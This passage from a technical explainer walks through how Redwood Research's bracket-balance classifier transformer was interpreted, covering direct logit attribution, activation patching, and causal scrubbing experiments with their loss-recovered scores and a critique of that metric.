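The table below shows the result each head should write to position 0 if it carries out its test perfectly. It covers the four strings from the beginning of this account and `)(()`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but begins with a closing one.

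| String | p_1 | Highest p_i | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 | Head 2.1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | 1/2 | 1/2, at positions 1 and 5 | pass | pass | balanced |
| `(()(` | 3/4 | 1, at position 4 | fail | fail | unbalanced |
| `())(()` | 1/2 | 2/3, at position 4 | pass | fail | unbalanced |
| `()))` | 1/4 | 1/4, at position 1 | fail | pass | unbalanced |
| `)(()` | 1/2 | 2/3, at position 2 | fail | fail | unbalanced |

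In `(())()`, head 0.0 writes almost nothing along d at position 1, because the opening and closing brackets cancel out. The MLPs treat this as equal totals, and the first bracket's token vector identifies it as `(`. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy both results to position 0. The proportion reaches 0.5 again at position 5 but never exceeds it, so there is no failing position for head 2.1 to concentrate its attention on.

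The string `(()(` has too many opening brackets. Its p_1 of 3/4 leads heads 1.0 and 2.0 to push toward "unbalanced". Positions 1, 2 and 4 all fail the horizon test, with proportions of 3/4, 2/3 and 1, so head 2.1 can get the same "unbalanced" signal from any of the three.

Only head 2.1 keeps the model from misclassifying `())(()` as balanced. The string begins with a ( and has equal numbers of ( and ), so heads 1.0 and 2.0 should push toward "balanced". At position 4, however, the proportion is 2/3. The MLPs mark that position as a failure, and head 2.1 gives it most of its attention. The resulting push toward "unbalanced" has to outweigh the other two heads.

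By contrast, the string `()))` has proportions 1/4, 0, 0 and 0, so it passes the horizon test at every position and head 2.1 should detect no error. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 have to reject the string using p_1 alone, which is well below 0.5.

The last string, `)(()`, would pass an equal-count test. If heads 1.0 and 2.0 ran only that test, head 2.1 would have to reject the string alone, using the proportion of 2/3 at position 2. Because heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check the first bracket, all three heads should push toward "unbalanced". The extra check would make little difference here, since 2/3 is easy to tell from 0.5. It would matter more in a string of 40 brackets with the same fault, where the proportion at position 2 would be only 0.513 but the first bracket would still be a closing one.

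## How was the mechanism found?

Redwood's 2022 write-up reports the conclusions of the original search but says little about the order of the steps. ARENA's exercise set 1.5.1 turns the search into a lesson that students can run on their own copy of the network. Its main sections, as listed in arena-in-12-weeks, run from "Bracket classifier" through "Moving backwards" to "Understanding the total elevation circuit". The course calculates total elevation by adding one for each ( and subtracting one for each ), so it equals e_1 with the sign reversed. The equal-count test checks whether the total is zero.

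The investigator works backwards from the output because it is the only part of the network whose numbers have a known meaning from the start. One logit stands for "balanced" and the other for "unbalanced", but nobody knows in advance what, for example, the 56 numbers at position 17 after the first layer represent. The investigator finds the components that change the logits, looks at what those components take as input, and repeats this until reaching the brackets.

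### Splitting the verdict into contributions

The final linear map reads the vector at position 0. Just before the final layer norm, that vector is a sum of ten terms, leaving aside constant offsets: the starting vector, the outputs of six attention heads and the outputs of three MLPs. Call these r_1 to r_10, and let u be the final map's row of weights for "unbalanced" minus its row for "balanced". Without the final layer norm, the difference between the two logits would be

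u·(r_1 + … + r_10) = u·r_1 + … + u·r_10.

Each term on the right is one component's direct contribution, which is positive if the component pushes toward "unbalanced". This calculation is called direct logit attribution. The starting vector at position 0 is the same for every string, so only the other nine terms can vary with the brackets.

The logits can't be split exactly into contributions from each component because the final layer norm divides by σ, the standard deviation of the entries in the summed vector, and every component affects σ. The usual remedy is to run the network on a string, record σ, and treat it as constant when dividing up the logits, which gives a linear approximation.

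A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the ten terms add up to 12 before the division, with 9 from one head and 3 from everything else, and σ is 3. The logit difference is then 4, and attribution assigns the head 9/3 = 3 of it. But removing the head's output also changes σ. If σ falls to 1, the remaining components give a difference of 3/1 = 3, so removing the head lowers the difference by only 1.

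Errors of this kind can be large. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared attribution with the true direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small. They measured the true effect by subtracting the head's output just before the final layer norm and recalculating the logits. The average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the true effect. The gap was zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without layer norm.

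Redwood's main plot doesn't use a linear approximation. For each string, Chan and colleagues took the output of one head, added the sum of all the other terms from a randomly chosen string, and passed the total through the real layer norm and final map. They report that linear approximations gave similar results, but give no figure for the difference. This suggests that the approximation is less of a problem here than in GPT-2 Small.

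Attribution can also credit a head for a contribution that later components cancel. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in a four-layer language model. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote roughly the negative of one first-layer head's output, and together they removed about 91% of it. When the model completed a sentence about a cupboard with "bottom" instead of "top", attribution gave the first-layer head some of the credit. The head got the same credit after the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text, so it could not have been using the sentence to choose the word.

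Later parts of the bracket network could cancel what an attention head writes. This is a bigger problem for head 1.0, which runs before the whole last layer, than for heads 2.0 and 2.1, which run before only the last MLP.

### Where the strings fell

In the student copy, attribution identifies head 2.0 as the largest contributor when the totals are unequal, and head 2.1 when the string fails the horizon test. To see how separate the two heads' roles are, Chan and colleagues plotted each string as a point, with head 2.0's push on the horizontal axis and head 2.1's on the vertical. Positive values meant a push toward "balanced".

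If head 2.0 did the start-open-and-equal-count test perfectly and head 2.1 did the horizon test perfectly, the points would form a cluster in each corner of the plot. The table compares this prediction with the result and gives each group's share of all possible strings of 40 brackets. Redwood's data had a different mix, with shorter strings and many more balanced ones.

| Tests the string fails | Share of 40-bracket strings | Predicted corner | What appeared |
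|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6% | Top right: both heads push toward "balanced" | As predicted |
| Start-open-and-equal-count only | 11.9% | Top left: only head 2.0 pushes toward "unbalanced" | As predicted |
| Horizon only | 5.7% | Bottom right: only head 2.1 pushes toward "unbalanced" | Head 2.0 also pushed about half of them toward "unbalanced" |
| Both | 81.8% | Bottom left: both heads push toward "unbalanced" | Head 2.1 pushed some of them toward "balanced" |

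The horizon-only strings begin with a ( and have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a head that checked only those two properties would not reject them. Yet head 2.0 pushed about half of them towards "unbalanced", so it must also be responding to something else. Chan and colleagues had some early evidence for a route through head 1.1, which can detect certain nesting errors and write the result at position 1. Head 2.0 reads that position one layer later. Head 1.0 cannot use that result because it runs at the same time as head 1.1.

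Many of the strings that head 2.1 missed were like `))))(`, where head 0.0's stray attention to earlier brackets hides the nesting error. Head 2.0 can still reject these strings because they have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both anomalies are evidence against the simple explanation of the heads, but they don't imply that the network misclassifies the strings.

The course version of the plot shows 3,604 strings. It reverses the sign, so positive values mean "unbalanced", and shifts the values so that balanced strings sit near the origin. Strings with unequal totals lie mainly along the axis for head 2.0, and strings that fail the horizon test lie mainly along the axis for head 2.1. Both heads contribute positive values for strings that fail both tests. The arena-in-12-weeks guide describes the heads' roles as overlapping and warns against assigning exactly one rule to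 each head.

The course plot leaves out strings that begin with ), so it can use the plain equal-count test without changing any string's group. Other people can use the exercises to check Redwood's analysis of the network, but not to find out whether a second network, trained from a different random start, would learn the same mechanism.

### Following head 2.0 back to the brackets

Direct attribution alone cannot go further, because head 0.0's important output is at positions 1 to 40 and the final map takes no input from those positions. The next step is to find where head 2.0 gets its information.

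Its attention pattern answers part of that question: at position 0, head 2.0 reads mainly from position 1. To find out what it takes from there, we can carry the "unbalanced" direction back through the head. Let s be the normalised vector at position 1 and M the matrix for the head's OV map, which turns s into what the head writes. If nearly all the attention goes to position 1, the head's output is close to M s. Its contribution to the verdict, with σ held fixed, is then proportional to

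u·(M s) = (Mᵀu)·s,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. So Mᵀu is the direction at position 1 that head 2.0 converts into evidence for "unbalanced". A vector at right angles to it may contain plenty of information about the string, but head 2.0 will not pass that information on to the logits.

The investigator can now repeat the split at position 1. When head 2.0 reads it, the vector there is a sum of seven terms: the starting vector, four head outputs and two MLP outputs. Measuring each term along Mᵀu shows which components supply the signal. This step needs a linear approximation to another layer norm, and arena-in-12-weeks warns that such approximations can hide a real path or exaggerate a weak one.

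This part of the search leads to the MLPs of the first two layers. An MLP's output is a sum in which each neuron contributes a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. Each MLP has 56 neurons, so there are only 112 to examine. For each neuron, the investigator can plot its activation at position 1 against the open proportion p_1 across many strings. If the activation doesn't depend on the totals, the plot shows no pattern. A neuron that helps with the equal-count test might stay at zero until p_1 passes 0.5 and then rise.

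The MLPs get the open proportion from head 0.0. The head's attention pattern shows that it reads the brackets from position 1 onward, and its OV map shows that it writes opposite vectors for ( and ). Head 0.0 takes its input directly from the starting vectors, so there are no earlier components to trace.

### Observing a signal and intervening on it

Most of these tools measure the network without intervening on it, so arena-in-12-weeks describes both direct logit attribution and fits between activations and a hypothesised quantity as correlational. The same caution applies to attention patterns, because a transformer can process nested brackets correctly even when the attention in one of its layers is close to random. An OV map comes from the weights rather than from correlations across strings, but it also doesn't show whether later components use what the head writes.

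Redwood's version of attribution goes somewhat further because it intervenes on the network, though only at the last step. It combines a head's output with the other terms from a different string, which changes the input to the final layer norm, and then recalculates the result. This tests whether head 2.0's output can change the logits, but not how the head produced that output.

Experiments on other bracket networks show that correlations can be misleading. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to predict the next bracket in strings with at least 20 kinds of bracket. To predict a closing bracket correctly, the networks had to identify the most recent unclosed opening bracket. A probe, which is a simple model trained to predict a quantity from activations, could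 read the nesting depth from the residual stream. Yet removing the directions that the probe used had almost no effect on the networks' accuracy.

On the harder versions of the task, blocking attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by about 97 percentage points for bracket pairs at least ten positions apart. Blocking attention to a randomly chosen position lowered it by only 1.4 points. Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggested that the attention mechanism also uses the depth and distance directions to select which positions to attend to, even though the networks can work without them.

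These results show why, without an intervention, a close fit between a neuron and the open proportion is weak evidence that a network uses that proportion. Redwood's network may still use its open-proportion signal, since its task is different and has no single matching bracket to look up.

In activation patching, the investigator runs the network on one string, replaces a chosen activation with its value from another string, and measures how the logits change. The replacement has to happen during the run so that every later component works with the new value. Janiak and colleagues recommend using patching alongside direct attribution because it can also pick up indirect effects.

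We can test head 0.0 on the balanced string `(())()` by replacing the head's output at position 1 with its output at position 1 in `()))()`. Only a third of the brackets in the second string are open, so the network should respond as though the numbers of open and closed brackets were unequal. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 should push toward "unbalanced". Head 2.1 should detect no failure at position 1, because a proportion of one third passes the horizon test. If the verdict changes, the equal-count route should be responsible.

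As a control, we can take the replacement from `())(()` instead. That string is unbalanced, but half of its brackets are open, so head 0.0's output at position 1 should be almost the same as for the original string, and the verdict should stay "balanced". If the verdict changed, the head's output would have to carry something other than the open proportion.

A different patch would test the horizon route. Position 5 of `(())()` holds a `(`, and we could replace head 0.0's output there with its output at the same position in a six-bracket string that ends in `((`. The proportion at position 5 would rise from one half to one, so head 2.1 should shift the model's answer toward "unbalanced". Head 2.0's output should barely change if that head performs only its own test. A large change would support the suggestion that head 1.1 sends head 2.0 information about nesting errors.

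The arena-in-12-weeks guide recommends patching head 0.0 as a causal check but reports no result. Patching can also help locate a step in a computation. Sharma and colleagues replaced activations at the closing bracket in a corrupted run with those from an intact run. This restored essentially nothing when done before the second layer's attention, but restored the correct answer every time when done just after it. Redwood's main causal evidence comes from causal scrubbing, which makes many such replacements at once.

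### Why the horizon route was harder to establish

The equal-count route passes through position 1 in every string. Head 2.0 reads from that position, where the relevant number is always p_1, so the investigator can follow a single direction back to head 0.0. Each link was measured separately, and the measurements together describe a complete path from the brackets to the logits.

Head 2.1 attends to whichever positions fail the horizon test. These vary between strings, so an attention pattern averaged over many strings reveals little about the head's behaviour on any one of them. The MLPs also have to apply the test at up to 40 positions. Tracing this route as thoroughly as the other one would require explaining both why head 2.1 attends to failing positions and what it copies from them, which Redwood's account does not do.

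The mix of strings makes the problem worse. Horizon-only failures, the unbalanced strings that pass the start-open-and-equal-count test, make up only 5.7% of all strings of 40 brackets. More than four-fifths of strings fail both tests, and on those a head that responded only to unequal totals would look much like one that checked for nesting errors. Head 2.0's unexpected pushes on about half of the horizon-only strings make the two even harder to tell apart.

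## Did the explanation survive when activations were swapped?

In the control patch for head 0.0, the replacement output came from `())(()`. Like the original `(())()`, that string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the network's classification should not change. Causal scrubbing consists entirely of such swaps. Chan and colleagues write down an explanation of the network, work out which activations it implies are interchangeable, and swap as many of them as they can in a single run. The network should still classify strings correctly if the explanation is right. Otherwise, some swaps will remove information that the network was using, and the loss will rise.

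A single patch tests one step in an explanation, and small errors can add up across steps even when each step passes its own test. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps together and gives one score for the whole explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, lists it as one of two popular ways to check causal claims about what the parts of a network do.

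### Writing the explanation as a graph

Chan and colleagues first draw the network's calculation as a graph. They can divide the calculation however they like, as long as the pieces together give the same output as the original network for every string. Their simplest graph has five nodes: heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1, the sum of everything else that reaches position 0, and the final step from the vector at position 0 to the verdict. The node for head 2.0 includes all the earlier calculation that the head depends on, so Chan and colleagues don't yet claim anything about how the head gets its result.

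Another graph describes the proposed algorithm, with each node computing a feature of the string. In experiment 1a, two nodes compute the equal-count test, one computes the horizon test, and a final node combines the results with a logical AND. Chan and colleagues then pair each node of the algorithm with a node of the network, matching the equal-count nodes to heads 1.0 and 2.0 and the horizon node to head 2.1.

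The pairing implies that if two strings get the same result on the equal-count test, head 2.0's output on one can replace its output on the other, however the head encodes that result. Any part of the network not paired with a part of the algorithm is supposed to be unimportant, so its output can come from any string.

Causal scrubbing is stricter than many tests of a proposed circuit, which replace only the activations outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that causal scrubbing also replaces activations inside the circuit. A head can be essential to the model's verdict and still fail the test if it responds to something other than the feature in the explanation.

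The test is also narrower than it might be. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that it uses the algorithm's graph only to pick strings that agree on a feature. It doesn't change a feature in that graph and check that the network's output changes to match. Interchange interventions, the other popular method in the 2026 review, do make that comparison. The earlier patch from `()))()` was closer to this kind of test, since it was supposed to change the verdict.

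### One run with five strings

Heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 all use the output of head 0.0, and the explanation may allow a swap on the path to one of them that would do damage on the path to another. Chan and colleagues therefore copy the network's calculation so that every path from the input to the final output has its own copy, and they call the result a treeified network. Each path can then receive a different string, and if they all receive the same string, the output is exactly the original network's.

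For each data point in experiment 1a, Chan and colleagues draw five strings. Here is one possible draw.

| String | Role | What it must share with the reference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Supplies the correct label | – | `(())()` |
| For head 1.0 | Supplies head 1.0's output | Equal-count result | `)(()` |
| For head 2.0 | Supplies head 2.0's output | Equal-count result | `())(()` |
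| For head 2.1 | Supplies head 2.1's output | Horizon result | `()))` |
| Random | Supplies everything else at position 0 | Nothing | `(()(` |

The test computes head 1.0's output on `)(()`, head 2.0's on `())(()`, head 2.1's on `()))` and all the other terms on `(()(`. It then adds these vectors at position 0 and passes the sum through the final layer norm and linear map. The network never runs on the reference string. The strings can have different lengths because position 0 holds [BEGIN] in all of them.

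All four input strings are unbalanced, but the explanation still predicts a confident "balanced". Heads 1.0 and 2.0 each receive a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and head 2.1 receives one that never drops below the horizon. If only these properties matter, the network should respond to this mixture as it would to a balanced string.

Two strings in the example could also push the model towards "unbalanced". The string for head 1.0 begins with a ), which that head apparently counts as evidence against balance. The string for head 2.0 has a nesting error, and that head pushed about half of such strings towards "unbalanced". Most draws cause fewer of these problems. If all the random strings had 40 brackets and, apart from the extra balanced ones, came from fair coin flips, about three-quarters of the strings with equal numbers of ( and ) would be balanced.

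When the reference is unbalanced, the string given to each head must match its result on that head's test. With `()))` as the reference, heads 1.0 and 2.0 get strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and head 2.1 gets a string that passes the horizon test and may even be balanced. The scrubbed network should then output "unbalanced". Chan and colleagues made 2,000 such draws for each experiment from a pool of 100,000 strings and averaged the loss.

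### Why not set the unimportant parts to zero?

To test the claim that a component's output carries no relevant information about the current string, Chan and colleagues replaced it with the component's output on a random string. The replacement keeps all the output's usual properties except its connection to the correct label. Researchers often test the broader question of whether a component matters by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Chan and colleagues object that this puts the network in a state that may never occur in normal use, with unpredictable effects on its performance. It also removes the ordinary variation in the output, which other components may rely on.

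At position 1, head 0.0 writes roughly (2p_1 − 1)·d, which is zero when exactly half the brackets are open. Setting this output to zero would therefore give the later layers the equal-count signal for every string instead of removing that signal. Replacing the output with its average would have nearly the same effect, because opening and closing brackets are about equally common in the data.

Random replacement is a demanding test, though. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) was inspired by causal scrubbing in how it checked circuits in transformers trained to have mostly zero weights. In early results, even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than a test that replaced activations with their averages. The study used averages instead, and states that its circuits are not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standards.

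### Turning a loss into a score

Chan and colleagues set the score's two reference points with experiments 0a and 0b. In 0a, the explanation is just that the network's output depends on whether the string is balanced. This allows swaps only between strings with the same label, which cannot change the average loss, so the loss stays at the original network's 0.0003. In 0b, the explanation is that the output is unrelated to the string, so they can shuffle the outputs across all the strings, and the loss rises to 4.30.

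The loss recovered shows where an explanation falls between these two:

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original) × 100%.

In experiment 1a, the loss is 0.52 for the scrubbed network, 4.30 for shuffled outputs and 0.0003 for the original network, so the score is (4.30 − 0.52) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or 88%. The score is not strictly a percentage, because it would be negative if the scrubbed network did worse than shuffled outputs and could exceed 100% if it did better than the original.

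A loss of 4.30 is far above the 0.69 that a network gets by giving each answer a probability of 50%, because shuffling leaves the network as confident as before. About 39% of the shuffled answers are wrong, and the right ones add almost nothing to the loss, so the wrong ones have an average loss of about 11. That corresponds to a probability of roughly one in 60,000 for the correct label. Chan and colleagues chose this baseline because they wanted to explain the network's particular guesses, and someone with no explanation would have to treat those guesses as unrelated to the strings.

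These are the results of the main experiments, with standard errors for the losses.

| Experiment | What the explanation claims | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0a | The output depends on whether the string is balanced | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| 0b | The output is unrelated to the string | 4.30 ± 0.12 | 0% | 61% |
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 do the equal-count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 88% | 88% |
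| 1b | As 1a, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 do the start-open-and-equal-count test | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 93% | 91% |
| 2a | As 1b, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on head 0.0 at position 1 and on the first bracket | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
| 2b | As 2a, and only φ(p_1) matters in head 0.0's output | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
| 3a | As 1b, and head 2.1 relies on the horizon result at each position | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% | 85% |
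| 3b | As 3a, with the adjusted open proportion | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 84% | 88% |
| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 ± 0.07 | 72% | 82% |

(The published figures have small inconsistencies. A loss of 0.55 gives 87% for experiment 2a, and the write-up's text has 0.56 for experiment 2b where its table has 0.53. Neither affects the conclusions.)

The scores don't climb steadily because the experiments change the explanation in different ways. Going from 1a to 1b, or from 3a to 3b, corrects a feature in the explanation, which should lower the loss. Going from 1b to 2a or 3a adds detail about how a head gets its result. The added detail permits more swaps, so any inaccuracy in it raises the loss.

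### A wrong feature that scored 88%

Experiment 1a used the plain equal-count test for heads 1.0 and 2.0. The scrubbed network was strongly biased towards predicting "unbalanced", with a loss of 1.31 on balanced reference strings and 0.25 on unbalanced ones.

Strings like `)(()` are part of the reason. They have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so under 1a they can replace a balanced string. By the same 40-bracket estimate, about 13% of strings with equal totals would begin with `)`. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get separate draws, so at least one would receive such a string for about a quarter of the balanced references.

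In Experiment 1b, the swapped-in outputs must instead come from a string that matches the reference on whether it both starts with ( and has equal numbers of ( and ). This rules out strings that begin with ) as sources for balanced references, and the loss on those references fell from 1.31 to 0.65.

The change could have raised the loss on unbalanced references, because when the reference fails the test, 1b allows heads 1.0 and 2.0 to receive strings like `)(()` in place of strings with unequal totals. If a closing bracket at the start were only weak evidence of imbalance for the model, the loss should have gone up, but it fell from 0.25 to 0.18.

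The fall likely comes from how 1a treats a reference such as `)(()`. It has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so heads 1.0 and 2.0 would usually receive balanced strings and push towards "balanced", while only head 2.1 would push towards "unbalanced". In 1b, heads 1.0 and 2.0 receive strings that fail their test, so all three heads push towards "unbalanced".

Together, the two experiments are good evidence that heads 1.0 and 2.0 respond to the first bracket as well as the totals. But Chan and colleagues point out that someone who had seen only 1a, with its score of 88%, would have had no clear sign of a mistake. The two versions of the test disagree only on strings that have equal totals and begin with a ), and those are rare in the data.

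Redwood Research lists this as a general limitation of the method. If two features always have the same value on the available strings, they allow the same swaps, and causal scrubbing cannot distinguish them. If their values nearly always match, using the wrong feature lowers the model's performance only slightly. One way to look for such mistakes is to run two experiments that differ only in whether a single component is scrubbed, then check which swapped-in strings hurt performance the most.

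Some of the remaining loss in 1b probably comes from nesting errors. A string like `())(()` starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of open and close brackets, so it can still replace a balanced string as the input to head 2.0. Since head 2.0 pushes about half of these strings towards "unbalanced", the swap will sometimes make a correct answer wrong.

### Following the equal-count result back to head 0.0

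Experiments 1a and 1b treat everything upstream of each head as a single block. Experiment 2a divides the blocks for heads 1.0 and 2.0 into parts. In this version of the explanation, the two heads depend only on head 0.0's output at position 1 and the token vector of the first bracket.

Chan and colleagues choose the strings recursively, working back from the network's verdict. If the reference is `(())()`, they first draw a string for head 1.0 that gets the same result on the start-open-and-equal-count test, such as `())(()`. The network doesn't run on either string, and the second only sets the conditions for the next draws. For head 0.0's output, they draw a string that gets the same result as `())(()` on that test, such as `()()`. For the first bracket, they can use any string that begins with `(`, even `(()(`, which has unequal totals. They repeat the procedure with fresh draws for head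 2.0.

The network runs on ten strings. Five have to agree on some feature (two each for heads 1.0 and 2.0, and one for head 2.1). The other five are random and supply everything the explanation treats as unimportant.

Chan and colleagues use one random string for all the unimportant inputs to the same node, and different strings for the unimportant inputs to different nodes. For example, the three MLPs, the first attention layer and head 1.1 all write directly to position 0, so they share a string. Without a rule like this, the result would depend on how someone drew the graph, such as whether an attention layer appeared as one node or as separate heads.

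The loss rose from 0.30 in experiment 1b to 0.55 in 2a, so the detail added in 2a is not entirely accurate. One likely omission is the suspected route from head 1.1 to head 2.0 for nesting errors. Experiment 2a treats that route as unimportant and fills it with output from random strings.

As a control, Chan and colleagues replaced head 0.0's output on these paths with its output on a random string. The loss recovered fell from 88% to 84%. They call the drop significant and conclude that head 0.0 has some role on these paths.

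The drop is surprisingly small if head 0.0 is the source of the equal-count result. On the 40-bracket estimate, about two-thirds of random strings have unequal totals. For a balanced reference, heads 1.0 and 2.0 would both receive an "unequal" signal more than 40% of the time, which should turn many correct answers into confident mistakes. But the loss rises only from 0.55 to about 0.69, which corresponds to a score of 84%. Perhaps other inputs at position 1 also carry information about the totals. Experiment 2a already randomises those inputs, so the heads might be receiving mixed signals even before the control begins. Whatever the reason, 2a supports head 0.0's role less strongly than its 88% score suggests.

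### Is the rest of head 0.0's output irrelevant?

Experiment 2b tested the formula for head 0.0's output. Chan and colleagues split the output at position 1 into φ(p_1), which is (2p_1 − 1)·d, and a residual, which is the remainder. This split doesn't change the output by itself. They then took the residual from a random string, but still took φ(p_1) from a string that agreed on the start-open-and-equal-count test.

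This swap is severe for a reference that passes the test. Half its brackets are open, so φ(p_1) is zero, and head 0.0's entire contribution at position 1 is the residual from an unrelated string. If that residual contained information about the totals, many balanced strings would look unbalanced after the swap.

The loss was 0.53, almost the same as in 2a. The result supports the claim that head 0.0 writes the open proportion along a single direction, and that the later heads don't need the rest of its output for this test. It doesn't add evidence that head 0.0 computes the right proportion for each string. As Chan and colleagues note, an error in that part of the explanation would already have raised the loss in 2a.

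### Forty chances to make a mistake

Experiment 3a has head 2.1 read a mix of vectors from different strings, whereas in experiments 1 and 2 it always reads one complete string. According to the explanation, the MLPs write the horizon result at each position, and head 2.1 only checks whether every position has passed. If so, the vector it reads at each position can come from a different string, provided that string has the same horizon result at that position.

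Suppose the string chosen for head 2.1 is `(())()`, which passes the horizon test at all six positions. Head 2.1 can then read each position from a different string. Each of those strings only has to pass the test at the position it supplies, and may be badly unbalanced elsewhere.

Chan and colleagues added restrictions to keep the combined input realistic. The string chosen for head 2.1 sets the number of brackets, n, and any string that supplies position i must have at least i brackets. Otherwise head 2.1 might receive several end markers at once, which never happens with a real input.

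Chan and colleagues swapped one position at a time, looked for patterns among the strings that produced a high loss, and found that the vector at the end marker carries some information about the last bracket. If that vector was swapped from `(()(` into a balanced reference, head 2.1 could receive evidence that the string ended in `(`. They therefore allowed swaps between end markers only when the strings had the same last bracket, which lowered the loss by about two standard errors.

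Even with these precautions, the loss rose to 0.97 and the score fell to 77%. The loss on balanced references was 3.61. Since about 26% of the strings are balanced, they account for roughly 0.94 of the 0.97 total. The scrubbed network made very few mistakes on unbalanced strings but rejected balanced ones far too often.

This kind of error is likely because head 2.1 concentrates its attention on any position that looks like a failure. No position in a single balanced string should look like one, but when the positions come from up to 40 separate strings, one misleading vector is enough to make the answer wrong.

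A small error rate per position grows quickly. If each vector has an independent probability ε of containing a false sign of imbalance, the chance that at least one of 40 does so is

1 − (1 − ε)^40.

This is 33% for an ε of 1%, 55% for 2% and 87% for 5%. Accuracy in experiment 3a was 85%. If nearly all the mistakes were on balanced strings, the scrubbed network rejected a little over half of the balanced strings. A false signal in about one vector in fifty would cause that, so a score of 77% is compatible with a description that is right at the great majority of positions.

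Swapping activations hurts performance much less when the reference string is unbalanced. If a string fails the horizon test or has unequal totals, the correct answer is already "unbalanced", so an extra false signal doesn't make the answer wrong.

### A better definition of failure

Some of the misleading vectors came from head 0.0's stray attention to earlier brackets. For example, position 3 of `(((())` passes the original horizon test, but its vector can look like a failure because both earlier brackets are open. Experiment 3a still allows that vector to replace the one at position 3 of a balanced string.

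Experiment 3b uses the adjusted open proportion, p_adj, which accounts for head 0.0's attention pattern. Position 3 of `(((())` fails by this measure, so its vector can no longer replace one from a position that passes. The loss fell from 0.97 to 0.68, with the improvement on balanced references, and the loss recovered rose from 77% to 84%. This result is a useful check that what head 0.0 does at each position affects head 2.1's output.

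When Chan and colleagues made the same adjustment in experiment 1b, the loss went from 0.30 to 0.33, a difference well within the noise. In that experiment, head 2.1 reads a complete string. A string with a misleading position like this one also has a real nesting error somewhere to the left of that position, so the whole string fails the horizon test and could never have replaced a passing string. The adjustment matters only when head 2.1 reads each position from a separate string.

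Two variations on 3a, called 3c and 3d, split the vectors further and scored higher, but for reasons that Chan and colleagues consider illegitimate.

The scrubbed network in experiment 3b had the same accuracy as the one in 1a, 88%, but a higher loss, so its wrong answers must have been more confident on average. This fits how head 2.1 works, since one apparent failure can turn a confident "balanced" into a confident "unbalanced".

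### Testing the whole account at once

Experiment 4 combines the detailed account of heads 1.0 and 2.0 from 2b with that of head 2.1 from 3b. According to Redwood Research, a single run can use up to 51 strings: four for head 1.0, four for head 2.0, 42 for head 2.1, and one for the remaining terms at position 0.

The loss was 1.22, the loss recovered was 72%, and the accuracy was 82%. Chan and colleagues observe that this loss is close to the sum of the losses in 2b and 3b (0.53 + 0.68 = 1.21). That might suggest the two accounts fail separately and their errors add up.

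However, 2b and 3b are both more detailed versions of 1b, which already has a loss of 0.30, so adding their losses counts that 0.30 twice. The extra detail adds 0.23 to the loss in 2b and 0.38 in 3b. If these increases were independent, the combined loss would be about 0.91. The actual loss is 0.31 higher, a difference of more than four times its standard error, so the errors seem to make each other worse. One plausible reason is that the model can sometimes still classify a balanced string correctly when either head 2.0 or head 2.1 gives a false signal, but not when both do.

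## How much of the network does the account explain?

The full explanation in experiment 4 recovered 72% of the loss. As a co-author pointed out in the comments under the 2022 write-up, this does not mean the network is mostly understood, because a model that ignores the string and always outputs a 26% probability of "balanced" has a lower loss than the scrubbed network.

### A guess that ignores the string

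About 26% of the strings are balanced. The constant guess has a loss of −ln 0.26 = 1.35 on each balanced string and −ln 0.74 = 0.30 on each unbalanced one, so its average loss is

0.26 × 1.35 + 0.74 × 0.30 = 0.573.

The loss in experiment 4 was 1.22, more than twice as high. We can also put the constant guess through the formula for loss recovered:

(4.30 − 0.573) / (4.30 − 0.0003) = 87%.

A model that answered "50%" every time would score 84%, the same as experiment 3b. Most of the scale from 0% to 100% is therefore below the score a model could get without reading any brackets.

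The table moves the zero point to the constant guess and keeps the original network at 100%.

| Experiment | Loss | Score with the constant guess as zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.52 | 9% |
| 1b | 0.30 | 48% |
| 2a | 0.55 | 4% |
| 2b | 0.53 | 8% |
| 3a | 0.97 | −69% |
| 3b | 0.68 | −19% |
| 4 | 1.22 | −113% |

Only experiment 1b clearly beats the constant guess. Experiments 1a, 2a and 2b are ahead by 0.02 to 0.05, which is little more than one standard error at best. All the experiments that break up the input to head 2.1 do worse than the guess, and so does the combined test.

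No explanation could make the scrubbed network output the constant guess of 26% every time, because causal scrubbing only recombines activations from real strings, and the network is confident on nearly all of them. The constant guess is therefore not a rival explanation of the network, and the shuffled network's 4.30 is a fair zero for measuring how much an explanation improves on having none. With that zero, however, 72% is a poor measure of the fraction of the network's skill that the explanation captures.

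### Confident mistakes

The author who raised the problem still considered the explanation meaningful, because swapping activations leaves the network as confident as before. In experiment 4, the scrubbed network was wrong on 18% of the strings. If its correct answers added almost nothing to the loss, its average loss on a mistake was about 1.22/0.18 = 6.8, which means it gave the correct label a probability of roughly one in 900. The constant guess never has a loss above 1.35 on any string. The order is reversed for accuracy, where the scrubbed network gets 82% and always answering "unbalanced" gets 74%.

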